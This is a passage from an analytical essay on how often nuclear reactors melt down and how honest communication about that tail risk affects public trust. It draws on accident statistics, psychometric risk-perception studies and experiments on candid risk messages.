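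The commission accepted all this in a statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January. It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also told its staff to keep using the method, chiefly to compare one design or accident sequence with another. Public television put it more bluntly. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* opened with the news that the government had admitted "some of the reassurance it had been peddling about nuclear safety was unfounded".

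Ten weeks later a core melted at Three Mile Island, after the kind of small leak and human error that Rasmussen's team had singled out. The accident restored the study's reputation among engineers, and the regulator then wrote the study's lessons into its rules. This history does not fully support either side of the argument over the organisational claim. An agency that wanted a reassuring pamphlet learned something alarming from the research it paid for, so public reassurance did not stop it from learning in private. But the regulator had the findings for more than three years before the accident and applied them only afterwards.

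### Counting the meltdowns

According to the IAEA, the world's power reactors had run for a total of 20,551 reactor-years by January 2026. Counts of how many of these reactors have melted down vary by source, since the agency publishes no full list of past accidents.

Raju counts eight melted cores at commercial power reactors up to 2012. Saint-Laurent in France had two (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany had one each, and Fukushima had three. The 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent melted 50 kilograms of fuel, while Chernobyl spread fallout over much of the northern hemisphere. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four core-melt accidents. They leave out the French and East German cases, include a 1967 accident at Dumfries in Scotland that Raju omits, and count Fukushima once because a single earthquake and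 tsunami caused all three meltdowns. They found one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years up to the end of 2011.

The table applies these lists to the 2026 total. No power reactor has melted since Fukushima, so the rates are somewhat lower than the original ones. The last column gives the 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising. The interval assumes that accidents happen independently, so the row that counts Fukushima's three cores separately has none.

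| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list, by reactor | 8 | 1 in 2,600 | – |
| Raju's list, Fukushima once | 6 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 9,300 |
| Rose and Sweeting's list, Fukushima once | 4 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 18,900 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 33,200 |

Wider definitions give higher rates. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes experimental reactors and gets 1 in 1,900, and a book chapter called *General Conclusions* gets 1 in 1,300 from 11 melts.

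If the true rate everywhere had been 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the world should have seen about one core melt by now. The chance of four or more would be about 1 in 50, and of six or more about 1 in 1,500. Rasmussen's figure was therefore probably too low, by a factor of perhaps three to six. That is within the factor of ten he privately allowed himself, and at the edge of the factor of five printed in the summary, which is roughly what the Lewis group had complained of. It was a respectable estimate for a first attempt, made when American plants of this kind had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt.

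The accident record is more consistent with the regulator's ceiling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants plants to show a calculated core-damage rate below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A world fleet at exactly that rate would have had about two core melts by now, with about a 15% chance of four or more. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) made a similar comparison soon after Fukushima, when the world's reactors had fewer total years of operation, and found three to five events where the ceiling predicted about one.

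For newer designs, Raju cites estimates of one core-damage accident per 1.4 million reactor-years for the French EPR, about one per 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000, and one per 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India. A former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of an accident in the country at "1-in-infinity".

### Whether old accidents describe new plants

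Engineers object that a rate averaged over 70 years and every kind of reactor does not describe any plant now running. Rasmussen's team studied two types of American water-cooled reactor, neither of which was used at Saint-Laurent or Chernobyl. A fairer test would use only American plants, but Rose and Sweeting count just one core melt there in 3,731 reactor-years up to 2011. With a single event, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 147,000 per reactor-year, which is consistent with widely differing estimates.

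The more important objection is that the industry learns from accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) describe this argument in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* but reject it. The Windscale fire of 1957 in England led designers to put several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. After Three Mile Island, American plants got full-scale control-room simulators and their own risk assessments. On this view, each accident happens at a plant unlike the plant in the previous accident, so nobody can combine the accidents into a single rate.

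Visualizing Energy reports that the core-damage rate at American reactors fell by a factor of five between 1992 and 2005. No American power reactor melted in those years, so this must be a calculated rate. Its decline shows that the plants changed in ways that lower the risk estimated by the assessments, but cannot establish that those estimates are accurate.

Independent evidence of learning is mixed. Core melts are too rare to show a trend, so statisticians look at smaller accidents. Rose and Sweeting found no learning in a list of 16 accidents compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper, apart from an early drop in the accident rate. In a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the yearly chance of an incident or accident fell from 1 in 100 per reactor in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010. Both lists depend on what operators and journalists chose to report. The absence of core melts since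 2011 is weak evidence of learning, because even at the old rate of 1 in 3,700 reactor-years, the chance of having none in the roughly 5,800 reactor-years since then would be about 21%.

Wheatley and colleagues found a more worrying pattern in a database of 174 accidents, which they measured by cost. Accidents costing at least $20 million became rarer until the late 1980s and then levelled off at two or three a year per 1,000 plants. The median cost of an accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail of the cost distribution grew heavier, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents. If that pattern is real, the industry got better at preventing common accidents but made less progress on rare, catastrophic ones. The finding rests on a handful of very large events, though, and the group's forecasts have changed.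 In 2015 the group estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, a later version, lengthened that period to between 60 and 150 years.

Wheatley and colleagues report another defence from specialists in risk assessment. Many assessments cover only normal operation, or only faults that begin inside the plant, so these specialists attribute the gap between calculation and record to what the analysts left out, not to a fault in the method. That may be correct as engineering, but people living nearby take "1 in a million" to mean their chance of losing their homes, whether the accident starts with a flood or a burst pipe.

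Raju used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that the true accident rate is as low as reactor makers state. He started with no opinion about the rate and updated on the accident record. With Fukushima counted as one accident, the probability for the EPR was about 3 in a billion billion. When he assumed that safety had improved exponentially, by up to a factor of 50 since the first reactors, the probability was still only 1 in 100 billion.

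Raju's calculation depends heavily on the assumption that today's reactors are at most 50 times safer than the earliest ones. Under that cap, if today's reactors were as safe as the EPR's makers calculate, the earliest could have had a core-melt risk no higher than 1 in 28,000, and the industry should have had about 0.14 core melts instead of six. Someone who thinks a new design is hundreds of times safer than the old fleet rejects that assumption. The calculation shows that the makers' figures cannot describe existing reactors, even with a generous allowance for progress. But it cannot rule them out for a reactor with hardly any operating history, and neither can anything else yet.

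### Explaining accidents away

This last difficulty is the main concern of John Downer's *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (2014), whose title refers to a town that emptied after Fukushima. Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, asks why nuclear power kept its credibility in so many countries after an accident that experts had thought close to impossible. He finds that commentators treated the accident as separate from the rest of the industry. Some blamed a freak of nature, some blamed a lax Japanese regulator and a dishonest operator, and others blamed an obsolete reactor.

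Downer answers each of these arguments. An industry that failed to foresee this tsunami has probably failed to foresee other hazards, and less than six months later an earthquake exceeded the design assumptions of the North Anna plant in Virginia. Investigators find negligent operators and weak regulators in every country that has both nuclear power and a free press. The obsolete design was still in use at 32 reactors. Better management might have prevented Fukushima, but that doesn't mean accidents will stop, just as crime won't end because any particular crime is preventable.

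His best point is that each excuse depends on something the official calculation left out, such as the behaviour of managers. Explaining an accident this way defends the reactor but undermines the estimate. If the explanation is right, the public had good reason not to believe the estimate.

Downer also doubts that anyone can verify such numbers. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a reactor type melts down less than once in 20,000 reactor-years would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or 145 years of running today's 415 reactors. For the rate of one in 1.6 million that Downer quotes for the EPR, the same fleet would have to run for more than 11,000 years. Until then the figure depends on the analysts' model, which is itself in doubt. Downer remarks that being 99% sure a reactor will not explode is of little use to someone who is only 50% sure of the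 99%.

Downer's argument is strong against precise odds but much weaker against the possibility of improving safety. Flying became far safer because investigators explained crashes one at a time and airlines fixed the problems they found, which from outside looks a lot like explaining accidents away. But airlines have enough flights to check whether the fixes work, while reactor operators may wait decades for the next test. Downer accepts that better design can make reactors safer, but he denies that anyone can know they have become as safe as the calculations require.

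### Admitting that releases will happen

Devanney wants far more nuclear power, but he rejects the belief that a sizable release is too unlikely to worry about, which he calls the "Negligible Probability Lie". He puts the rate at one release per 4,000 reactor-years, which is in line with the record. He repeats Weinberg's calculation for a decarbonised planet with something like 25,000 large plants. At that rate, there would be about six releases a year, and one every few years even if the plants were 10 or 20 times safer.

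Devanney thinks the industry loses public trust for decades whenever a release exposes its denial that releases will happen. He also thinks denial has been ruinously expensive, because a regulator who has promised that there will never be a release can always find another precaution to demand. He blames this for pricing nuclear power out of the American market by 1975, before Three Mile Island. He therefore wants the industry to say publicly that releases will happen, and society to regulate nuclear power like any other useful and hazardous activity. His account supports the trust claim, but he asserts the loss of trust without measuring it. On mitigation, he wants nearly the opposite of what most advocates of candour want, because he hopes that admitting the risk will reduce spending on preventing it.

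All this depends on what Devanney calls the "Intolerable Harm Lie", the belief that a release would be too catastrophic to permit. Radiation regulators generally use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to the total dose, however small the dose and however slowly a person receives it. Devanney thinks this is badly wrong, because cells repair the damage if it arrives slowly enough. He cites a study of 173,000 people on the coast of Kerala in India, where natural radiation is high. The most exposed group had slightly less cancer than neighbours who had received far smaller doses. He concludes that radiation from Fukushima did no detectable harm to the public and that thyroid cancer caused by Chernobyl killed about 15 people.

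These claims are disputed. United Nations scientists attributed about 5,000 thyroid cancers to Chernobyl among people who were under 18 at the time, according to Visualizing Energy. That need not contradict Devanney's figure, since thyroid cancer is usually curable. Downer finds estimates of total deaths ranging from 4,000 to 985,000, and much of the spread comes from modelling choices, including which theory of radiation's effects on the body researchers adopt. Accidents also cause harm besides cancer. More than 2,200 Fukushima evacuees died of causes such as stress, exhaustion and the closure of hospitals, and by late 2013 the Japanese government had set aside about $80 billion for the clean-up. Devanney would reply that fear of harmless doses caused most of this. Even if he is right, these deaths and expenses still resulted from the accident, and the next accident will have similar consequences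 unless people believe him.

Devanney's estimate of how often releases happen stands up well and does not depend on any of this, but his advice to the industry does, because it combines an admission about probability with a new reassurance about harm. An operator who followed it would tell the neighbours to expect a release somewhere in the world every few years and not to worry about it. If the low-dose science then went against Devanney, the operator would have made the same kind of mistake as Kouts.

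## What surveys show about experts, the public and trust

The error in Rasmussen's odds is too small to explain why engineers and the public see reactors so differently. In the late 1970s Slovic and two other psychologists in Oregon, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, found that the two sides were judging different quantities. They asked people to rate a long list of hazards and looked for patterns in the answers, an approach called the psychometric method.

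### Rating thirty hazards

Each participant ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, including motorcycles, surgery, swimming, pesticides and nuclear power. They gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant they judged an item 20 times as risky as the least risky one. The participants were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 college students, 25 members of a business and professional club called the Active Club, and 15 experts who assessed risks for a living, among them an economist, a lawyer and a biologist.

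The table shows where each group ranked nuclear power and how closely the group's scores matched each hazard's annual deaths, which the researchers could estimate for 25 of the 30 hazards. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no match.

| Group | Rank of nuclear power (1 = riskiest) | Correlation with yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 0.62 |
| College students | 1 | 0.50 |
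| Active Club | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 20 | 0.92 |

The experts evidently took "risk" to mean deaths per year. The League members and students estimated fewer deaths in an average year from nuclear power than from anything else on the list, so expected annual deaths do not explain their high rating of its risk.

When the researchers asked how many more people would die if next year were a disastrous one, respondents expected it to be not much worse than an ordinary year for most hazards. But for nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. Slovic and his colleagues thought these figures extreme compared with the 3,300 immediate deaths in the *Reactor Safety Study*'s worst case. That worst case also included 45,000 later cancers, however, so an answer of 10,000 or 20,000 was within the official range. Opponents of nuclear power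 went further, expecting a serious accident in their lifetime that could kill hundreds of thousands or even millions. They were right to expect an accident, but most estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl are far lower.

Participants also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and how well science understands it. Many of these ratings were correlated, and the researchers reduced them to two factors. The first, dread, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and likely to kill. The second, unknown risk, is high for hazards that are new, or whose effects are delayed or poorly understood. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of almost every scale. Medical X-rays also expose people to radiation, but participants rated them as far more benign. The experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

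Apart from the experts, these were small groups from one part of the United States, but researchers have replicated the findings on nuclear power over several decades and in many countries, according to the U.S. National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023). The same chapter describes a newer experiment that tried to separate dread from accident risk. In a sample of 1,226 Americans, each person designed an electricity supply for 2050 that would halve greenhouse gas emissions. All of them were shown how much death and illness each of six energy sources causes, but only half were shown the sources' names. Those who did not know which source was nuclear gave it about 26% of the total, and those who knew gave it about 19%.

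The National Academies treat the seven-point difference as the effect of the label. That effect need not be irrational, because people can also infer facts from the word "nuclear" that death rates don't measure, such as that the plant will produce long-lived waste and that they will have to trust someone to look after it.

### What the averages hide

Slovic's team predicted the lay groups' average risk scores almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, from their ratings of dread and severity and their death estimates for normal and disastrous years. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, who studied attitudes to nuclear waste, thought this was a statistical illusion. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* he calculated that the psychometric model explains only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk when it is applied to individual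 answers instead of group averages.

Both figures can be right. If a hazard's dreadfulness accounts for one part of the variation in people's scores and personal quirks account for four parts, dread explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in individual scores. Averaging the scores of 40 people mostly cancels out the quirks, shrinking them from 4 parts to 4/40 = 0.1. Dread then explains 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%, of the variation in the averages, which is a correlation of 0.95.

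The psychometric studies are therefore good evidence about why people in general fear reactors more than X-rays, but much weaker evidence about why one neighbour fears the local plant and another does not. An operator at a public meeting has to deal with these differences between individuals.

Sjöberg could explain well over 60% of the individual differences in the perceived risk of nuclear waste by people's attitude to nuclear power, their general sensitivity to risks and their specific fear of radiation. The model leaves open why some people dislike nuclear power. Since those people will naturally call its waste dangerous, one could object that the model explains very little, but Sjöberg rejected this objection. He also found that twice as many respondents denied nearly all risk as saw extreme risk everywhere.

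### How much trust explains

Slovic and his colleagues called the public's rejection of nuclear power a crisis of confidence in the scientists, officials and companies that managed the technology. *The perception gap*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2012, after the Fukushima accident, takes a similar view. It argues that public acceptance depends on trust in the managers and on whether people see a direct benefit to themselves, and that differences in knowledge cannot explain the gap between experts and the public in any simple way. It still calls for better public information about radiation.

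Sjöberg also found that, within the general population, people who know more about a hazard rate its risk about the same as people who know less. Experts see much less risk than the public, but Sjöberg pointed out that expertise may not be the reason, because people who already think nuclear power is safe may be more likely to become nuclear engineers.

He disagreed about trust. In the data he reviewed, the correlation between trust and perceived risk was only about 0.3, so trust accounts for about 9% of the differences in perceived risk between people. This effect is larger than it sounds. If both trust and perceived risk follow a bell curve, about 60% of the less trusting half of the population see more risk than the typical person, compared with 40% of the more trusting half. Survey answers are also imprecise, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Even so, many people trust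 the operators but fear the plant, or distrust the operators but do not fear the plant.

Sjöberg's explanation was that people think there are limits to what anyone knows. Members of the public and politicians both believed that technology had many unknown effects, and this belief predicted their sense of risk better than trust did. Nuclear waste experts thought little in their field remained unknown. On this account, a resident can believe the engineers are honest and competent and still worry that they have missed something. Kaplan and Garrick's category for unforeseen scenarios allows for the same possibility.

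If Sjöberg is right, people already believe that an operator's analysts may have missed something, so admitting it may do less harm than managers expect. But any trust the admission earns would do little to reduce the public's fear.

Michael Siegrist, a Swiss psychologist, has spent much of his career arguing the other side. He and his colleagues hold that people who know little about a hazard use trust as a shortcut, and that they trust those who seem to share their values. For example, when health authorities disagree about which vegetable caused an outbreak of food poisoning, consumers tend to follow the source they trust more. But in a review of the field, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) concluded only that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group. Sjöberg's low figure could therefore hold for some hazards and a higher one for others.

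Researchers agree more about what trust consists of. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reviewed studies that had linked trust to more than a dozen qualities and reduced these to three: expertise, concern for the public, and openness. The paper's own postal surveys, about mobile phones and building on former industrial land, found the usual ranking, with scientists and doctors near the top and business and government near the bottom. People generally accept that companies know what they are doing, and industry does badly mainly on concern and openness. A nuclear operator that wants more trust would therefore probably gain more from proving its motives than from displaying its expertise.

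### Good news, bad news and what people already think

Slovic based the asymmetry principle partly on a survey about an imaginary nuclear plant. Participants rated how much each of 45 statements, each describing good or bad management of the plant, would change their trust. Eiser and White re-analysed the 103 participants' answers and found that bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points on a seven-point scale, while good news raised it by 3.07.

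Behind these averages, the effect on trust varied widely between statements. Donations to local charities barely raised trust, while a local board with the authority to close the plant raised it more than any other good news. The worst news included falsified records, drunk employees, a cover-up and the lack of an adequate emergency plan. An operator gained little trust by having an evacuation plan but lost a great deal by not having one.

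Slovic's choice of industry may have produced part of the imbalance. Most people in these studies already disliked nuclear power, so the bad news fitted their views. When Eiser and White described the same 12 events as happening in the pharmaceutical industry, which people disliked less, good news moved trust more than bad news did. *Trust in Risky Messages* (White, Pahl and colleagues, 2003) reports a similar result for food additives. Among its 235 participants, bad news about colourings outweighed good news only for those who already disliked them. For vitamins, which most people like, good news had the larger effect. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people with firm opinions about genetically modified food also gave more weight to news that supported those opinions.

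People's existing trust in an industry also affects how they respond to news about it. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who distrusted the nuclear industry had less trust in it after both good and bad news than people who had trusted it at the start. The distrustful group also found bad news more informative than good news. An operator with a poor reputation may therefore benefit least from candour, because its neighbours are the least inclined to see candour as a good sign.

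The type of news also affects trust. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) compared single events at a nuclear plant, such as a successful repair or a leak, with standing policies, such as how the plant trains its staff. The table shows the average change in trust on a three-point scale, ignoring direction.

| | Good news | Bad news |
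|---|---|---|
| A single event | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| A policy | 1.69 | 1.68 |

Bad news about single events had nearly twice the effect on trust of good news, but good and bad news about policies had equal effects. The study had fewer than 40 participants, but the asymmetry was also smaller for policies in Slovic's original data. These results suggest that an operator would gain more trust from a permanent rule, such as publishing every safety inspection, than from a single frank announcement.

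These researchers came closest to testing acknowledgement in a study of warnings. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, sorted managers' decisions about danger into four kinds: correctly raising an alarm, raising a false one, missing a real danger and correctly judging that all is well. In each case, managers could either tell the public or keep quiet. In the nuclear version of the study, 64 people rated how each of the eight combinations would change their trust in the plant's managers.

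Openness raised trust slightly, by an average of 0.22 on a three-point scale, and secrecy lowered it by 0.80. Whether the managers were right about the danger made little difference. Trust rose more when they shut the plant down and warned residents because of a faulty alarm than when they warned of a real danger. Trust fell most when managers missed a danger and hid the mistake. It fell much less when they admitted the mistake, even though in that example they had wrongly ignored a corroded tank, which then leaked toxic material.

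This supports the trust claim, since candour reduced the loss of trust after a real failure, and it is evidence against the fear that any mention of danger destroys trust. But a false alarm is over in a day and ends with good news, whereas a tail risk persists. The participants rated one incident at a time, and Eiser and White expect that people would forgive one false alarm but not a string of them. The participants were also predicting their reactions to an imaginary plant, and people may react differently to a real one.

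Eiser also has evidence from a real accident, because he and two colleagues happened to survey people living about 16 kilometres from a British nuclear plant shortly before Chernobyl. When they surveyed the same people afterwards, opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's views before the accident were the best predictor of their views after it.

### Low trust as a symptom or a sound judgement

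Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, think that distrusted companies and agencies, which usually ask how to win trust back, are often asking the wrong question. Experts used to assume that the public would agree with them if it knew more, which is now known as the "knowledge deficit model". Bearth and Siegrist argue that many have since replaced it with a "trust deficit model", in which the public would agree with experts if it trusted them more. Both models assume that somebody knows how worried people should be and deserves their trust.

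Japan's safety myth about nuclear power shows that more public trust is not always better. Before 2011, residents who doubted the official assurances had a more accurate view than those who believed them, and a campaign that raised the doubters' trust would have left them worse informed. An institution should want people's trust to match its conduct, but the usual survey question about how much people trust an institution cannot show whether the two match.

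Bearth and Siegrist use Germany after Fukushima as their main case. German and Swiss newspapers wrote about what the accident meant for their own reactors, while French and British papers focused on the tsunami. Chancellor Angela Merkel, until then a strong supporter of nuclear power, said she was no longer willing to accept its small remaining risk. After she publicly acknowledged this tail risk, Germany sped up the shutdown of its plants. An election was near, and Bearth and Siegrist think politicians changed position partly because they feared losing the public's trust.

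However, Siegrist and the psychologist Vivianne Visschers surveyed attitudes before and after the accident and found that falling acceptance of nuclear power was more closely linked to people seeing less benefit in it than to their seeing more danger. An ethics committee appointed after the accident had promised that Germany could replace its reactors quickly, cleanly and cheaply, and people saw little reason to keep a risky source of electricity if a safer one was available. This explanation is persuasive, though Bearth and Siegrist admit that nobody can tell whether newspapers shaped these attitudes or reflected them.

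### Support for nuclear power, 1979 to 2026

The American polls go back furthest, and they suggest that acceptance depends on much more than trust. In 1976 Weinberg wrote that public acceptance of nuclear power was "the question that we missed rather badly". The National Academies describe a cycle since then, in which opposition rose after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and each time opinion drifted back to a roughly even split over several years.

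Ann Bisconti, a pollster who has long worked with the nuclear industry, notes in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021) that support for building more plants did not drop until three years after Three Mile Island, when the energy crisis had ended and Americans no longer thought they needed the plants. In her polls, the share of Americans who rated plants as safe (at the upper end of a seven-point scale) rose from 35% in 1984 to 57% in 2021.

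The oddest result is that American confidence in the safety of nuclear plants rose after Chernobyl. When the news broke, the industry tested its messages overnight in 50 interviews. Most interviewees did not believe the true statement that a reactor's fuel cannot explode. They responded best to the statements that American companies had made their plants safer after Three Mile Island and that a containment building, which the Soviet plant lacked, would hold in an accident. Within a week the industry published an advertisement headed "Why what happened at Chernobyl didn't happen at Three Mile Island". By May, 66% of Americans remembered hearing about the differences between Soviet and American plants.

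This counts somewhat against the trust claim, since a reassuring message worked just after an accident. But the accident was in another country, and one of the two best messages began by admitting that American plants had needed to improve. The campaign was also the sort of explaining away that Downer criticises. Although Americans thought their plants were safer, their support for nuclear power fell slightly for a few months before recovering in the autumn.

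Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour using nuclear energy. Support reached 62% in 2010. In 2016 a majority was opposed, the only time that has happened. By March 2025 support was back at 61%, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Bisconti Research (2026) found support at about three-quarters, the highest since its series began in 1983. The National Academies point out that polls linked to the industry have nearly always shown more support than opposition, but here both series have risen. Bisconti Research also says most Americans are "fence-sitters" who only somewhat favour or somewhat oppose nuclear power. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 52% gave one of those two answers.

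Gallup attributes the swings to energy prices. It found that Americans have been more open to nuclear power when oil was expensive and less open when it was cheap, and the 2016 low came when petrol prices were relatively low. Petrol prices don't affect how safe reactors are or how honest their operators are, so these swings are changes in acceptance and weak evidence about trust. The National Academies likewise attribute the revival of interest in France and Japan largely to worries about energy security, and doubt that it will outlast the crisis that caused it.

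Americans have become more supportive of nuclear power, but more of them still oppose a plant in their own area than favour one. In March 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019. Asked about a plant in their own area, 45% were in favour and 53% were opposed, compared with 34% and 63% in 2001. Support for a local plant was much higher among men (60%) than women (31%), and 46% of women were strongly opposed, twice the share of men.

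These questions measure only acceptance, so it is harder to show that acceptance rose while trust did not. Bisconti's safety ratings come closest to measuring one part of trust, the belief that operators are competent, and they fell steadily from 2014 until 2021. From 2016 to 2019, opinion in Gallup's main series recovered from majority opposition to an even split. Acceptance therefore seems to have recovered while confidence in safety was still falling. But the two series come from different pollsters, and the share of Americans who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power fell from 35% to 32% between 2015 and 2019. Neither series measures whether people think operators are honest, the part of trust that acknowledgement is most likely to affect.

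### Cause and effect

If a survey finds that people who trust a plant's operator see less danger in the plant, trust may have made them less afraid. Or they may have been unafraid already, perhaps because they like the jobs or the cheap electricity, and trusted the operator because the plant seemed harmless. *Trust and Risk Perception* points out that most of the research consists of surveys, which reveal little about cause, and calls for experiments on whether trust is a consequence of people's attitudes.

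A third possibility is that a general feeling about nuclear power drives both answers. If liking nuclear power had a correlation of 0.55 with trust and −0.55 with perceived risk, and trust and perceived risk had no other connection, a survey would find a correlation of about −0.3 between them (0.55 × −0.55). That is the size of the link Sjöberg reported, and in this example it would exist even though trust had no effect on perceived risk.

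The three explanations lead to different forecasts for an operator. If trust reduces fear, being frank about the possibility of a meltdown could eventually win some acceptance for the plant, provided it increases trust. If trust follows from liking nuclear power, frankness will do little to increase either, and the operator's standing will rise and fall with the price of electricity. A single survey, however large, would give the same results in each case. Following the same people over time, as Eiser did around Chernobyl, helps to show which attitude changes first, but researchers can rarely time a survey for just before an accident.

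## Experiments on telling people about risk and uncertainty

Experiments can show what causes a change in trust, which surveys leave open. If researchers randomly assign people to read either a frank message or a reassuring one, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including how much they like nuclear power, so any difference in trust afterwards comes from the message. The drawback is that volunteers spend only a few minutes reading about a danger that may not exist. Most of the messages have also been about vaccines, because governments urgently needed to know how frank to be during the COVID-19 pandemic.

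The experiments use different rating scales, so researchers convert the results into a common unit called d. This is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. If d = 0.2 for trust in an official, a random member of the more trusting group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the message made no difference. At d = 0.5, this rises to 64%. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, and most of the effects below are small.

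### Admitting a vaccine's drawbacks

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, described a hypothetical vaccine to more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. Some descriptions gave specific good or neutral facts, and others gave specific bad ones, such as that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. A third kind was vague and comforting, calling the vaccine "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

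Specific bad news about the vaccine made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, vague reassurance also lowered acceptance, weakened confidence in the authorities and encouraged conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns (2024), in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, interpret the results as showing that specific bad news reduced willingness barely more than vague reassurance did. If so, an official who chose reassurance would have lost trust for almost no gain in willingness to take the vaccine.

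Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argues that people who hesitate because of honest bad news have reasons for hesitating, so the authorities can still talk to them. He also expects openness to help when people need a further dose or face another health crisis. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, because they recorded only how people reacted to a description.

The result is good evidence that candour can move trust and acceptance in opposite directions. It is weaker evidence on the public-support claim, because the officials in the experiment admitted a flaw in a form of protection, the vaccine, rather than a danger that people needed protection from. A nuclear official would be making a similar admission by saying that evacuation can kill frail residents, as it did after Fukushima. Petersen's results suggest that residents would trust that official more but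 be less willing to leave.

In one of the experiments in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* (2021), with about 2,100 British adults, detailed trial results had no significant effect on participants' beliefs about the vaccines, worries about side effects or willingness to be vaccinated.

The effect of framing also depends on whether people trust the speaker. *How should doctors frame the risk of a vaccine's adverse side effects?* (Juanchich et al., 2023) reports four experiments in which a doctor described the chance of side effects either positively or negatively. Positive framing worked better when the doctor was trustworthy and had the opposite effect when the doctor was untrustworthy. However, after serious concerns arose about one of the COVID-19 vaccines, unvaccinated people responded better to a trustworthy doctor who stressed the risk. A nuclear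 operator whose neighbours already distrust it is in the position of the untrustworthy doctor, so describing the odds positively could harm it.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccination. Of these, 265 said that the way scientists and politicians had talked about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of the 265, or roughly a fifth of everyone surveyed, felt that key information was missing. People are not reliable judges of why they hold their opinions, though, and someone who already disliked vaccines might well blame the scientists and politicians.

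### A balanced message about a new reactor

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested a message about nuclear power. They rewrote official texts written to persuade so that they followed five published rules for communicating evidence: inform rather than persuade, give both benefits and drawbacks, disclose uncertainty, say how good the evidence is, and correct misunderstandings in advance.

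In the nuclear experiment, 1,034 British adults read one of two texts, of about the same length, on a possible new power station. The persuasive text, which Kerr's team assembled from government policy documents, described nuclear power as reliable and low in carbon. It stated that the project would create 10,000 construction jobs and mentioned the industry's commitment to cut building costs by 30%. The balanced text added that nuclear electricity cost more than renewables and that running the plant safely and storing its waste were challenges. It also gave ranges for the costs, noted that the evidence for the job figures was weak, and corrected the belief that nuclear plants emit carbon when they generate power.

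Readers of the balanced text rated its producers' trustworthiness at 4.63 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.35 among readers of the persuasive text (d = 0.20). They also trusted the information itself slightly more (d = 0.17). But readers of the persuasive text were more in favour of building the plant, regardless of their earlier views on nuclear power.

Kerr and colleagues did not measure support for the plant before people read the texts, so they cannot tell whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced one lowered it. If the balanced text did lower support, it is unclear which drawback was responsible, because the text mentioned cost as well as safety. Someone who learns that wind power is cheaper has a good reason to oppose a reactor without fearing it. The text also described safety as a challenge for the plant's operator and did not tell people that they could lose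 their homes.

The balanced text gained trust mostly among people who disliked nuclear power or had no firm view. Kerr's team found the same pattern with vaccines. They had 1,959 unvaccinated adults read either the persuasive or the balanced message, and on average readers trusted the two about equally (the difference in trust in the producers, d = 0.09, was not significant). Most of these adults already thought the vaccines safe and effective, and such people react much the same to either text. Those who doubted the vaccines found the balanced text more trustworthy and were less angered by it. The persuasive text did slightly better only among the 14% keenest on the vaccines.

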